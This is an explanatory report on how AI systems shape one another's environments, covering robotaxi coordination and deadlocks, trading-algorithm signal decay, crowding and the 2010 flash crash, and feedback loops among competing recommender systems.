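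Field experiments suggest that people do react differently to automated cars to some extent. Chung and colleagues describe one in which people did so only when they could see that the car was automated. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes another in which only drivers who trusted the technology followed the automated car more closely. Such reactions could fade or grow as people get used to robotaxis.

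### Who goes second at a four-way stop

At an intersection where every approach has a stop sign, drivers have to work out between themselves who goes first. Rahmani and colleagues found about 2,600 encounters at such intersections in the Waymo and Lyft recordings, most of them between two human drivers and the rest between a person and an automated car. They measured the gap between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths met and the second vehicle reaching it. They also calculated the hardest braking that the second vehicle would have needed to stop before that point. These are the averages for vehicles whose paths crossed:

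| Who goes second | Gap, Waymo data | Gap, Lyft data | Braking needed, Waymo data | Braking needed, Lyft data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, after another person | 4.08 s | 4.68 s | 0.53 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
| A person, after the automated car | 3.83 s | 3.85 s | 0.69 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |
| The automated car, after a person | 5.33 s | 7.35 s | 0.39 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |

People who went after an automated car would have had to brake harder than people who went after another person. The difference is a third of a standard deviation in the Waymo data and half of one in the Lyft data, and it is statistically significant in both. The shorter gap is statistically significant only in the Lyft data. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people slow down late because they aren't sure whether the automated car is giving way. This is plausible, but nobody asked the drivers about it. The encounter itself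 determines who goes first, so the two groups may also differ in how fast the cars approached or which car arrived earlier. Even the highest average required braking is far below the 3.35 m/s² threshold Hu and colleagues used for dangerous braking.

The two companies' cars also differ from each other. A Lyft car left a gap 2.7 seconds longer than people in the same recordings did, and a Waymo left one 1.3 seconds longer. People also seem to have forced Lyft's cars to give way more abruptly. Some of this may come from the setting, since Lyft recorded only in Palo Alto and Waymo in six cities. If the difference is real, though, a forecasting model can't treat all automated cars as a single category. A model that learned how automated cars behave from Waymos would predict that a Lyft car crosses about two seconds earlier than it does.

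Chung and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the drivers in 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's data into a more cooperative group and a more aggressive one. A larger share of Waymos than of human drivers fell into the cooperative group, both among cars changing lanes and among cars that had to let them in. The researchers present this as a demonstration of their method rather than a firm finding, because the data contain inaccuracies.

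### What Waymo's public recordings leave out

The results on intersections and lane changes rely on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the clips with footage of driverless taxis that they filmed from a helicopter over Phoenix in January 2023. When the taxis set off from traffic lights, followed other cars or changed lanes, their behaviour fell outside the range in the clips. In particular, the clips contained too few short headways and too little sudden braking.

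Zhang and colleagues point to several possible causes. Waymo smooths each vehicle's recorded path using later frames as well as earlier ones, which can remove abrupt movements. The clips are also too short to show how a driver adapts over several traffic lights. All the driving dates from before 2021, although Waymo has since added maps and sensor data. Phoenix has its own roads and traffic, so the comparison can't separate flaws in the recordings from real differences in driving.

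Even if every position in the clips is exact, a rival developer's model would learn from them how Waymos drove before 2021, and Waymo has changed its software since then. The smoothing may matter less for comparisons between groups of human drivers, because Waymo presumably processed every group's paths in the same way. Hu and colleagues used a different Waymo collection and found that its recorded speeds did not always match its recorded positions.

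### Deadlock on a narrow street

Automated vehicles are in deadlock when each is waiting for another to move, in a closed circle. Suppose that two cars meet on a street with parked cars on both sides and room for one of them to pull in. Each has to choose whether to proceed or wait. The table gives invented figures for the seconds each car loses:

| | The other car proceeds | The other car waits |
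|---|---|---|
| This car proceeds | Both are blocked and lose 120 s | This car loses 0 s, the other 10 s |
| This car waits | This car loses 10 s, the other 0 s | Both hesitate and lose 20 s |

If oncoming human drivers proceed in 10% of such encounters, a car that proceeds loses an average of $0.1 \times 120 = 12$ seconds, and a car that waits loses an average of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$ seconds. A car that has learned from these records should therefore proceed. But if the oncoming car is automated and has learned from similar records, it will also proceed, and the two will meet nose to nose, an outcome to which each assigned a probability of only 10%.

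Waiting becomes the better choice once oncoming vehicles proceed more than about 15% of the time. Retraining may still not solve the problem. If both developers retrained only on encounters between their own two cars, each car would learn that the other always proceeds, so both would wait. In the next round of retraining, each would learn that the other always waits, and both would proceed again. The forecasts of the three navigation apps eventually alternated in the same way.

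Better data can't remove every deadlock. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that two cars with identical policies will make the same choice in a perfectly symmetric situation. This assumes that the policies don't choose at random. If both cars proceed or both wait, they can't get past each other. The paper cites reports of cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots.

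Cars with different policies can fail to coordinate when they meet on a narrow street. One company might program its cars to give way if they are nearer to a place to pull in, and another might give priority to whichever car entered the street first. Either rule would work if every car followed it. But if the first company's car is farther from the place to pull in and the second company's car entered first, both will proceed.

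Identical policies can also cause trouble without a deadlock. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos lined up behind one van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently stopped in their lane, and a double solid line kept them from passing. Some human drivers would probably have crossed the line, which would have shortened the queue. A car trained on human traffic might well fail to predict a queue of 23.

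### Searching for deadlocks in simulation

Developers usually test a driving system in simulation with one automated car among scripted vehicles, so the tests can't produce a deadlock between automated cars. DoppelTest, an earlier testing tool, puts several cars with the same driving system into one scene. It looks for dangerous situations, such as cars coming too close to each other, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters the most promising scenes. According to Cheng and colleagues, it is meant to find faults in the individual system, such as its responsibility for a violation, rather than failures of cooperation.

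The paper's own tool, STCLocker, searches for deadlocks directly. For each moment of a simulation, it draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and the second seems likely to enter the first car's path. A closed loop of arrows counts as a deadlock. If there is none, STCLocker scores the scene by how often the cars' paths cross and how close together in time the cars reach a crossing point. It then changes the cars' starting times or routes to create more conflict.

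Cheng and colleagues tried this at an intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. They tested Roach, an end-to-end system trained by trial and error, and OpenCDA, a modular system whose cars can exchange messages. The table shows how many deadlocks a human reviewer confirmed, averaged over five repetitions with two hours of searching per run:

| Search method | Roach | OpenCDA |
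|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 5.4 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| STCLocker | 46.4 | 48.2 |

STCLocker flagged almost twice as many deadlocks for OpenCDA as for Roach (122.8 against 65.4), and Cheng and colleagues conclude that Roach cooperates better. But most of the extra cases were false alarms, and after human review STCLocker's counts for the two systems were nearly equal. The random scenes support the conclusion better, since they produced four times as many confirmed deadlocks for OpenCDA as for Roach. Either way, being able to exchange messages did not prevent deadlock.

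These figures don't measure how often deadlocks happen on real roads, because the tool is designed to create difficult scenes. The simulated cars also had perfect information about their surroundings. All the automated cars in a scene ran the same software, so the tests did not cover rival companies' cars following incompatible rules.

### Austin and Los Angeles

In October 2026, cars from three rival companies were involved in a standoff on a narrow street in Austin. A Waymo and a Zoox met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab became caught up in the standoff. The fullest account is a short item that a user uploaded to the portal 凤凰网, and it relies on the person who filmed the cars for its description of their movements. Herger, who posted the video on October 26, had already seen standoffs between two robotaxis.

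At the time, Austin was the only city where all three companies offered rides. Tesla had opened the Cybercab service to the public on September 4, so the other two companies had less than two months of public Cybercab traffic to learn from. That makes distribution shift more plausible, though it doesn't rule out incompatible rules. The Cybercab's repeated reversing suggests that one car backing up to make room may not be enough if the others don't move into the space.

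In another Austin incident, in November 2026, a passenger in a Cybercab posted pictures of it stuck between two Waymos. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the passenger's explanation that one Waymo had turned into the wrong lane while the other came up from behind. A single driving error is enough to explain the pictures, although they look like a failure of coordination between companies. The same error would have left a human driver in the Cybercab's place stuck too.

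On December 27, 2024, a Waymo turning right in Los Angeles hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at low speed. The robot had crossed the street, reached the kerb and backed up slightly before heading for the ramp. Pedestrians rarely move like that, so a car trained mainly on pedestrians might well have predicted the robot's path badly. But the Waymo could also have detected the robot too late or miscalculated its own turn. Serve's staff can control the robots remotely, so the Waymo may have been reacting to a person's decision rather than another AI system's.

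A single video or crash can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes show the order in which things went wrong, but not how common the failure is, because people rarely post videos of robotaxis passing each other without trouble. Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had over 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas by late October, so there may have been many uneventful encounters, which would also have to be counted to estimate a failure rate.

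A video also cannot show what each car predicted the others would do. To find out whether distribution shift was to blame in Austin, an investigator would need the cars' logs, including the probability the Waymo assigned to each of the Cybercab's possible movements. The investigator could then replay the scene in simulation with a human driver in place of the Cybercab. If the Waymo predicted the human driver's movements well but the Cybercab's badly, that would be good evidence that the other system caused the shift. Comparing cities with and without a second operator could also help find the cause.

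### Simulation, marking lamps and messages

Developers could add other companies' driving policies to their simulations. This is the only one of the usual remedies that can reveal a bad forecast or a deadlock before it happens on the road. The difficulty is getting the policies. A company can test its cars against copies of themselves, as STCLocker does, but it has to reconstruct a rival's policy from recordings, and the Waymo clips show how quickly those go out of date. Rivals could let each other run their current software in a shared simulator without revealing the code, though they would have to repeat the tests after every important update. (Whether they should have to warn each other of such updates is a separate matter.)

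A visible mark would be a cheaper way to improve forecasts. In 2023, California and Nevada allowed Mercedes-Benz to fit turquoise lamps that light up while the car is driving itself. Another car that detects the lamp can use a forecast made for automated vehicles instead of one made for people. But Waymo's and Lyft's cars behaved differently at intersections, so a lamp that doesn't identify the company leaves out useful information. It also doesn't settle which car goes first. And if people react differently only to cars they can recognise as automated, more visible marking could increase that change in behaviour, which makes forecasting harder. Robotaxis with large roof sensors are already easy to recognise, so this drawback mainly concerns cars that otherwise look ordinary.

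Vehicles could exchange messages to decide which goes first. On the narrow street, one car would only have to signal that it will wait, and the other to confirm that it will proceed. Qi and colleagues warn that delays and ambiguous protocols make such schemes fragile, particularly between different companies' cars. Two cars can also offer to wait at the same moment, which recreates the deadlock. The companies would therefore need a common tie-break rule as well as a common message format. For example, each car could draw a random number, and the car with the higher number could go first. Even then, the system would not help with human drivers or with cars from companies that hadn't joined.

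Qi and colleagues propose a method that needs no messages between cars. Each car keeps both solutions open and watches what the other vehicle does. A small difference, such as one car slowing slightly earlier, then pushes both towards the same solution. They prove that, under certain conditions, this works even between two identical cars, and with any other car that is trying to carry out one of the acceptable solutions. The proof covers only two vehicles at a time, so it would not have applied to the three vehicles in Austin. Still, a company can adopt the method without its rivals' agreement, so it is sensible to try while there is no common message standard.

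## Trading algorithms in markets shaped by other trading algorithms

Two trading models that predict the same price rise compete for the same profit, whereas two driverless cars both benefit if each predicts the other correctly. Each trading model makes the prediction less valuable to the other by acting on it. The damage can build up over years as investors put more money into trading on a signal. It can also happen within days, when funds with similar holdings all have to sell, or within minutes, when programs react to one another's orders.

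### How buyers use up a signal

Suppose a favourable headline means that a share now priced at $100 will be worth $101 tomorrow. Every 10,000 shares that traders buy on the news, costing about $1 million, raise the price by 10 cents. All of them pay the resulting price, plus 10 cents a share in trading costs. If $K$ million follows the signal, each share earns

$$0.90 - 0.10\,K$$

dollars. The figures are invented.

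| Capital following the signal | Price paid | Profit per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100.10 | 80 cents | $8,000 |
| $3 million | $100.30 | 60 cents | $18,000 |
| $4.5 million | $100.45 | 45 cents | $20,250 |
| $6 million | $100.60 | 30 cents | $18,000 |
| $9 million | $100.90 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained when only $1 million followed the signal has learned that the price rises another 90 cents after it buys. With $9 million in the market, the price rises only 10 cents after the same headline, which is an example of concept shift. If the $9 million arrives a second earlier, a slow model's order for 10,000 shares goes through at $101 and loses 10 cents a share after costs, even though the model predicted the share's value exactly.

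Some traders regularly act before others. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade in a popular American stock index future over several days in May 2010. The fastest traders normally did 34% of the buying that accepts the best available offer. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before that offer rose and 15% just after.

### Published predictors and ChatGPT's reading of the news

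Academic journals provide a good test of signal decay because the date a signal became public is known. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, by McLean and Pontiff, followed 97 variables that published studies had found to predict stock returns. After a study's data ended but before its publication, returns from trading on its predictor were 26% lower than in the study. After publication, they were 58% lower.

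The 26% is an upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, since researchers who search through many patterns will find some that worked by chance. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the studies and traded on them. Returns fell less in shares that were risky or hard to trade, as the example would suggest, since high costs keep other buyers away. This is strong evidence that a signal becomes less profitable when others trade on it, though these investors were of every kind, and many presumably used no AI.

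In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) come closer to the case of AI systems by having GPT-4 label headlines about 4,123 American companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They used only headlines from after its training data ended. A strategy that bought shares with good overnight news and bet against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% on the first day, before trading costs, and 0.19% on the second. The headlines had no effect after that.

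The strategy became less rewarding over time. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by how much the return varies, changed as follows:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link to the spread of language models suggestive, but the evidence may be weaker than that for the first drop, from 6.54 to 3.68. The first figure rests on a single quarter, and most of the drop happened before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, although some hedge funds had adopted generative AI earlier that year. The timing of the later declines fits better, but changing market conditions could have contributed to them too.

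In i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira thinks the simple version of the ChatGPT strategy has probably stopped working but might do better in less efficient markets. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that simple conversational prompts now produce inconsistent excess returns and predictions barely better than chance. This is consistent with the strategy decaying, but the two studies tested different things, so comparing them doesn't measure a decline.

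A developer can respond by retraining, but there may be no profit left for even a perfectly retrained model to earn. Retraining also needs data. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared GPT-4 with simpler models that they retrained every month on the previous six months of news and returns. On overnight news, the best simpler model had a Sharpe ratio of 2.53, close to GPT-4's 2.97. On news from trading hours, where the simpler models had a quarter as many examples, it reached 1.71, compared with 2.63 for GPT-4.

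### Why a model's loss can be the market's gain

In the example, the price is 90 cents too low when $1 million follows the signal and 10 cents too low when $9 million does, so somebody who sells that day for unrelated reasons gets 80 cents more per share in the second case. McLean gave the same explanation to Fortune (2012): investors who trade on a published strategy bring prices closer to what the companies are worth, which makes the strategy less profitable.

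A fading signal therefore often benefits everyone except those who trade on it. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that large companies' share prices had already adjusted fully to bad news, while small companies' share prices kept falling. If language models let more investors understand a headline at once, small companies' share prices should become more accurate too.

Traders in the example stop buying at $100.90 because the last 10 cents wouldn't cover their costs. If research is expensive, they will stop earlier, because their profits have to pay for it.

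Some price changes that algorithms cause don't reflect information about companies. One way to tell is to check whether the change lasts. A price that moves to $100.90 and stays there probably reflects some news, whereas a price that collapses and recovers within half an hour probably doesn't.

### Crowding and the losses of August 2007

McLean and Pontiff found that after a predictor of stock returns was published, the returns from trading on it moved more closely with those from other published predictors, which suggests that many investors were using the same research. Investors who combined several of these predictors to spread their risk were therefore less well protected than the older data implied.

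In the week of August 6, 2007, a number of hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that at least one large portfolio had to be sold quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which then came under pressure to sell too.

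Borrowing makes such a chain reaction possible. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows enough to hold $80 million of shares, the most it is allowed at eight times its own money. If the shares fall by 2%, the fund loses $1.6 million, and its remaining $8.4 million lets it hold only $67.2 million of shares. It has to sell $11.2 million, a seventh of what it still owns. If twenty such funds hold the same shares, they all have to sell at once, and the price falls again. Their forecasts about the companies may still be correct, but the funds have to sell before they can find out.

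Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, quoted by Khandani and Lo, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, as this description implies, nobody should ever see even one such move. It is far more likely that the risk models had the wrong distribution, because they had learned from years when fewer funds held the same shares or when funds had no need to sell them together.

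Khandani and Lo inferred what happened without seeing the funds' own trades, by simulating a typical strategy and comparing the results with hedge-fund returns. In a later analysis with transaction data, they found signs of a brief sell-off on the morning of August 1 and a longer one from the opening on August 6 until 1 p.m. They concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing some of their capital on August 8. They call these conclusions conjectures, but a shared need to sell explains sudden losses across so many funds much better than slow signal decay does.

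### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in minutes and soon regained most of them, without any news that could explain it. The staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to the E-mini, a future whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Their report, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length, gives this sequence, in New York time:

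- 2:32 p.m.: In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in its shares. Its program aims to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- 2:32 to 2:45: Fast traders and others buy the first contracts. Some of them sell the matching shares at the same time, so the fall spreads to the stock market.
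- 2:45:28: Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange, CME, pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes and the E-mini soon begins to recover, but many individual shares keep falling.
- 3:08: The E-mini is almost back where it started.

The selling program's rule was reasonable as long as heavy volume meant many buyers, but fast traders were selling contracts to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone required the program to sell another 2,400 contracts. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours; this one took about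 20 minutes.

Fast traders' usual habits were harmless on an ordinary day but became harmful when one seller was selling 75,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the fast traders' holdings with price changes, second by second, and found no significant change in the pattern as prices fell. Together, the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the days studied, so they could not have absorbed the sale. Shortly before the trading pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further.

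Not everyone accepts the regulators' account. The seller, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, pointed out that its 75,000 contracts were a small part of the 5.7 million traded that day, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. That is about 1.3%, but a share of the whole day's trading is weak evidence of the sale's effect during the few minutes when buyers were disappearing. In 2015 the American government also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out.

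Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (*The Flash Crash*, 2016) consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. The orders were far from the current price, and orders of that kind had little or no relation to later price movements on the days studied. They find the data consistent with the explanation that the large sale caused the crash in an already unsettled market. But they can't rule out that some program reacted to Sarao's orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows what rules the programs followed.

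The crash also doesn't tell us how learning systems behave. The selling program followed a fixed rule, and would have done the same on any other day with the same volume. What the crash does establish is that automated traders can create conditions for one another that none of their designers planned for, even if no program changes. (The chaos theorem for hedge funds concerns models that do keep changing.)

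### How circuit breakers limit the damage

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. It works even if nobody knows which program is causing the trouble, unlike rules that require firms to test their algorithms in advance.

CME's safeguard was meant to stop one particular chain reaction. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. In 2010, CME's system paused trading in the E-mini if a series of these orders would have moved the price outside a range of six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a single opening price.

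This interrupts several loops at once. A program that sells in proportion to recent volume has no new volume to respond to, and slower traders have time to notice that prices are low and place buy orders. The auction also matches these orders with the waiting sell orders in one batch, so a sale no longer depends on which buyers are there at that instant.

CME Group (2010) maintained that its safeguards had worked as designed. The E-mini recovered almost immediately after the pause, but this doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades in a fund tracking the same index had been arriving later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and the recovery began right afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. The pause may also have been necessary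 for the data to catch up, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

A trading halt in one market can't protect people in another. After E-mini trading resumed, Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 a minute later. Over 20,000 trades across more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

Circuit breakers would also have done little for the funds in August 2007, because a fund that has to repay a lender still has to do so after a five-second pause, or the next morning. Circuit breakers don't help with signal decay either, where prices move in the right direction but leave less profit for latecomers.

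### What learning traders do to each other in simulation

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which trading programs learn from one another's behaviour. In each period, two programs trade a new asset whose true value they know. Other traders place random orders, and a further group buys when the price is below its long-run average and sells when it is above, regardless of the news. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the combined total of the programs' orders and the random orders. The asset's true value then becomes public.

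Each program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,x)$, the value of placing an order of size $x$ in situation $s$. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After every trade the program updates one estimate:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\Big[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just made, and the last term is the highest estimate for the new situation $s'$. In the main runs, new experience had a weight of $\alpha = 0.01$ and future profit a weight of $\rho = 0.95$. The programs mostly choose orders at random at first, then rely more and more on the table. They can't communicate, and they have no information about whom they are trading against.

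The programs learned to trade less on what they knew than competitors would, and so made higher profits. In the earlier example, two traders who each do the best they can against the other will buy 30,000 shares each, raise the price to $100.60 and earn $9,000 apiece. If they buy only 22,500 each, they earn $10,125 apiece, but the price rises only to about $100.45, further from the share's true value of $101. In the simulations, too, the more the programs' profits exceeded the competitive level, the less informative the price was about the asset's true value.

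Restraint is hard to sustain because either trader could make about $11,390 in that round by buying 33,750 shares. When there are few random orders, though, the price reveals such a purchase. Early in the simulation, large orders look profitable because the rival is still trading at random. Once both programs favour large orders, profits fall and their earlier estimates are wrong, a distribution shift that each program causes for the other. The programs then learn that small orders are more profitable after a moderate price movement, while large ones remain best after a sharp one. If one program trades too much, the price jumps, both start placing large orders, and they lose their extra profit for a while.

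When there are many random orders, neither program can infer from prices what the other did, but profits stay high because both programs learn to trade too cautiously. If a large order coincides with bad luck, it produces a heavy loss, so the program lowers its estimate of what such orders earn, stops placing them, and never finds out that the loss was unusual. After good luck, it keeps placing them until the estimate comes back down. This bias is strongest for large orders, so both programs end up avoiding them too often, and each earns more because the other does.

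Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there is none. This is a fair objection to the word, especially for the second outcome, which is closer to a shared error, but it doesn't affect the finding that prices become less informative.

The result is much less certain to hold in real markets. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per millisecond, that would take from one trading day to more than eight years, and traders in real markets don't learn a share's true value every millisecond. Real markets also have more informed traders, and adding traders reduced the extra profits in the simulation. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues describe the study as qualitative and a "proof-of-concept".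 The study shows that programs can reach this outcome without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that any have done so in a real market.

### Whether shared models make traders act alike

The main simulations used identical learning programs. Dou and colleagues argue that real trading firms may end up with similar programs by building on the same foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies supply. They compare the supplier to the hub of a wheel, connecting competitors that never communicate with each other. They also report that Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading already cooperate without human input.

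Shared models matter for signal decay and crowding even if no fund earns extra profits from restraint. Two funds that give the same model the same headline will often get the same answer, and then their orders add up as in the first table. If they also borrow heavily, they may later have to sell the same shares at the same time. Funds can still differ in their prompts, private data and how long they hold a share, so using the same model doesn't necessarily mean they make the same trades.

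Competition may not create much variety either. Dou and colleagues let their programs choose how advanced a learning method to use. Both programs often settled on less advanced methods, even though either could have gained by switching to a better one while the other didn't switch. Engineers at real firms would probably notice such an opportunity. But a firm that switched would change the market for all the others, whose models had learned to trade against its old model.

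## Recommender systems that learn from users and catalogues shaped by other systems

A music service's recommender system, the program that picks songs for each listener, determines which songs people see. Listeners can click only on those songs, and their clicks become the training data for the next version. The service can't look up whether a listener would have liked a song it never showed them, whereas a trading firm can look up what happened to a share it decided not to buy. Other companies' AI systems also affect the training data by shaping listeners' habits, competing for their time and generating many of the songs in the catalogue.

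### How a recommender narrows its own data

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop for a single system. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items appeared in every round. Each user then picked the item with the highest value of

$$n^{-0.8} \times P$$

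where $P$ is how much the user expects to enjoy the item and $n$ is its place in the recommended list. Under this rule, an item in tenth place has to promise 6.3 times as much enjoyment as the item in first place to get the click.

Chaney and colleagues used a simulation to test four common kinds of recommender, based on items' popularity, the match between items' attributes and users, friends' choices, and hidden patterns in who had chosen what. For comparison, they included a recommender that ranked items at random and an ideal one based on users' true tastes. In one version of the simulation, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and retrained every round after that.

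To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar one in the recommender's own data. They calculated each pair's overlap by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen, then compared it with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training run, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With constant retraining, it rose above that level for all four recommenders and kept growing, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their items least had generally become most like their partners.

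This happened without any incentive to change users' tastes, which stayed fixed throughout. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) offers some support from a real shopping site. It found that among users who followed recommendations, the range of clicks narrowed more than the range of purchases. A recommender trained on clicks would therefore overestimate how narrow its customers' interests are.

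Developers may not notice the problem in testing. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), most remedies for biased recommendations have been evaluated over only a single round of training and testing. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, little went wrong in the single-round case.

### Habits formed on another service

When a user switches services, the old service's rankings can affect the data that the new service's recommender learns from. Suppose a listener would rate a folk song 0.6 and a pop song 0.4, but the old service lists the pop song first and the folk song tenth. By the formula above, the pop song scores 0.4 and the folk song only 0.1, so the listener picks the pop song and saves it to a playlist. If the listener later moves the playlist to a new service, its recommender will infer a preference for pop.

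A service can correct for its own rankings if it keeps a record of them, as Chaney and colleagues advise, but the new service in this example doesn't have the old one's records.

The same problem affects developers who test their models on public data. Many use ratings from MovieLens, a film site with its own recommender. Chaney and colleagues warn that these data favour models similar to the one that produced them, so a developer may choose the wrong model for an audience that has never used MovieLens.

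*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that over 53,000 people moved to the music service Deezer from other services in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This shows that listeners bring generated music with them when they switch. However, one track was enough to be counted, and a friend or a search could have led them to it, so the figure doesn't show that another service's recommender chose the music. Deezer also didn't report whether its own recommendations were any worse for these people.

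### Services that divide users between them

*Competing AI* found that rival predictors tend to specialise in the users they attract. In one simulation, four small neural networks had to recognise five hand postures. When users were good at choosing an accurate network, each network ended up recognising only one or two postures well. In a version with competing recommenders, users remembered which ones had served them well, and the recommenders also did worse for a randomly chosen user.

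Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, describe the process with two update rules. Users move first:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{t+1} \propto \alpha_{ij}^{t}\, e^{-\gamma R_i(\theta_j^t)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of its time that group $i$ spends on service $j$, and $R_i(\theta_j)$ is the group's average loss under that service's model. The number $\gamma$ sets how readily people switch, and the sign $\propto$ means that the shares are rescaled to add up to one. Each service then retrains on the users it now has. Dean and colleagues allow small steps as well as full retraining, which gives

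$$\theta_j^{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_{ij}^{t+1} R_i(\theta)}{\sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_{ij}^{t+1}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the size of group $i$.

Take two equally large groups of listeners, one that wants only old songs and one that wants only new ones. The model $\theta_j$ is simply the proportion of new songs that service $j$ recommends, and the loss is the squared distance from what the group wants. A fully retrained service then recommends new songs in proportion to the demand among its current listeners. At the start, service 1 has 55% of the first group's time and 45% of the second's, and service 2 has the rest. With $\gamma = 2$, the rules give:

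| Round | Old-song fans' time on service 1 | New songs on service 1 | New songs on service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

Service 1's audience changes because service 2 offers an alternative. Without service 2, half of service 1's listeners would still want new songs. Listeners' average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.01, but the loss service 1 would have on a randomly chosen listener rises from 0.25 to 0.49. If service 2 closed and its listeners moved to service 1, service 1 would recommend almost nothing but old songs to an audience half of whom wanted new ones.

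Dean and colleagues prove that, apart from fragile special cases, outcomes are stable only when each group uses a single service. They also prove that the total loss never rises as users switch and services retrain, although it can get stuck at a high level. Suppose that three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users, and that their ideal models are 0, 1 and 5. With two services, the total loss is lowest when the small group has one to itself. But if the small group starts out sharing a service with the second group, neither switching nor retraining will separate them, and the total loss stays almost six times as high as it could be.

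The two studies seem to disagree about whether more competition helps because they assume different amounts of data. *Competing AI* finds that users can be worse off when there are too many predictors, and the best number in one test was 16. Dean and colleagues find that splitting a service in two tends to lower the total loss, though some groups do worse. *Competing AI* divides a fixed number of examples among the competitors, whereas Dean and colleagues' theory assumes that every service can measure its users' average loss exactly. The first assumption is more realistic for small companies and the second for very large ones.

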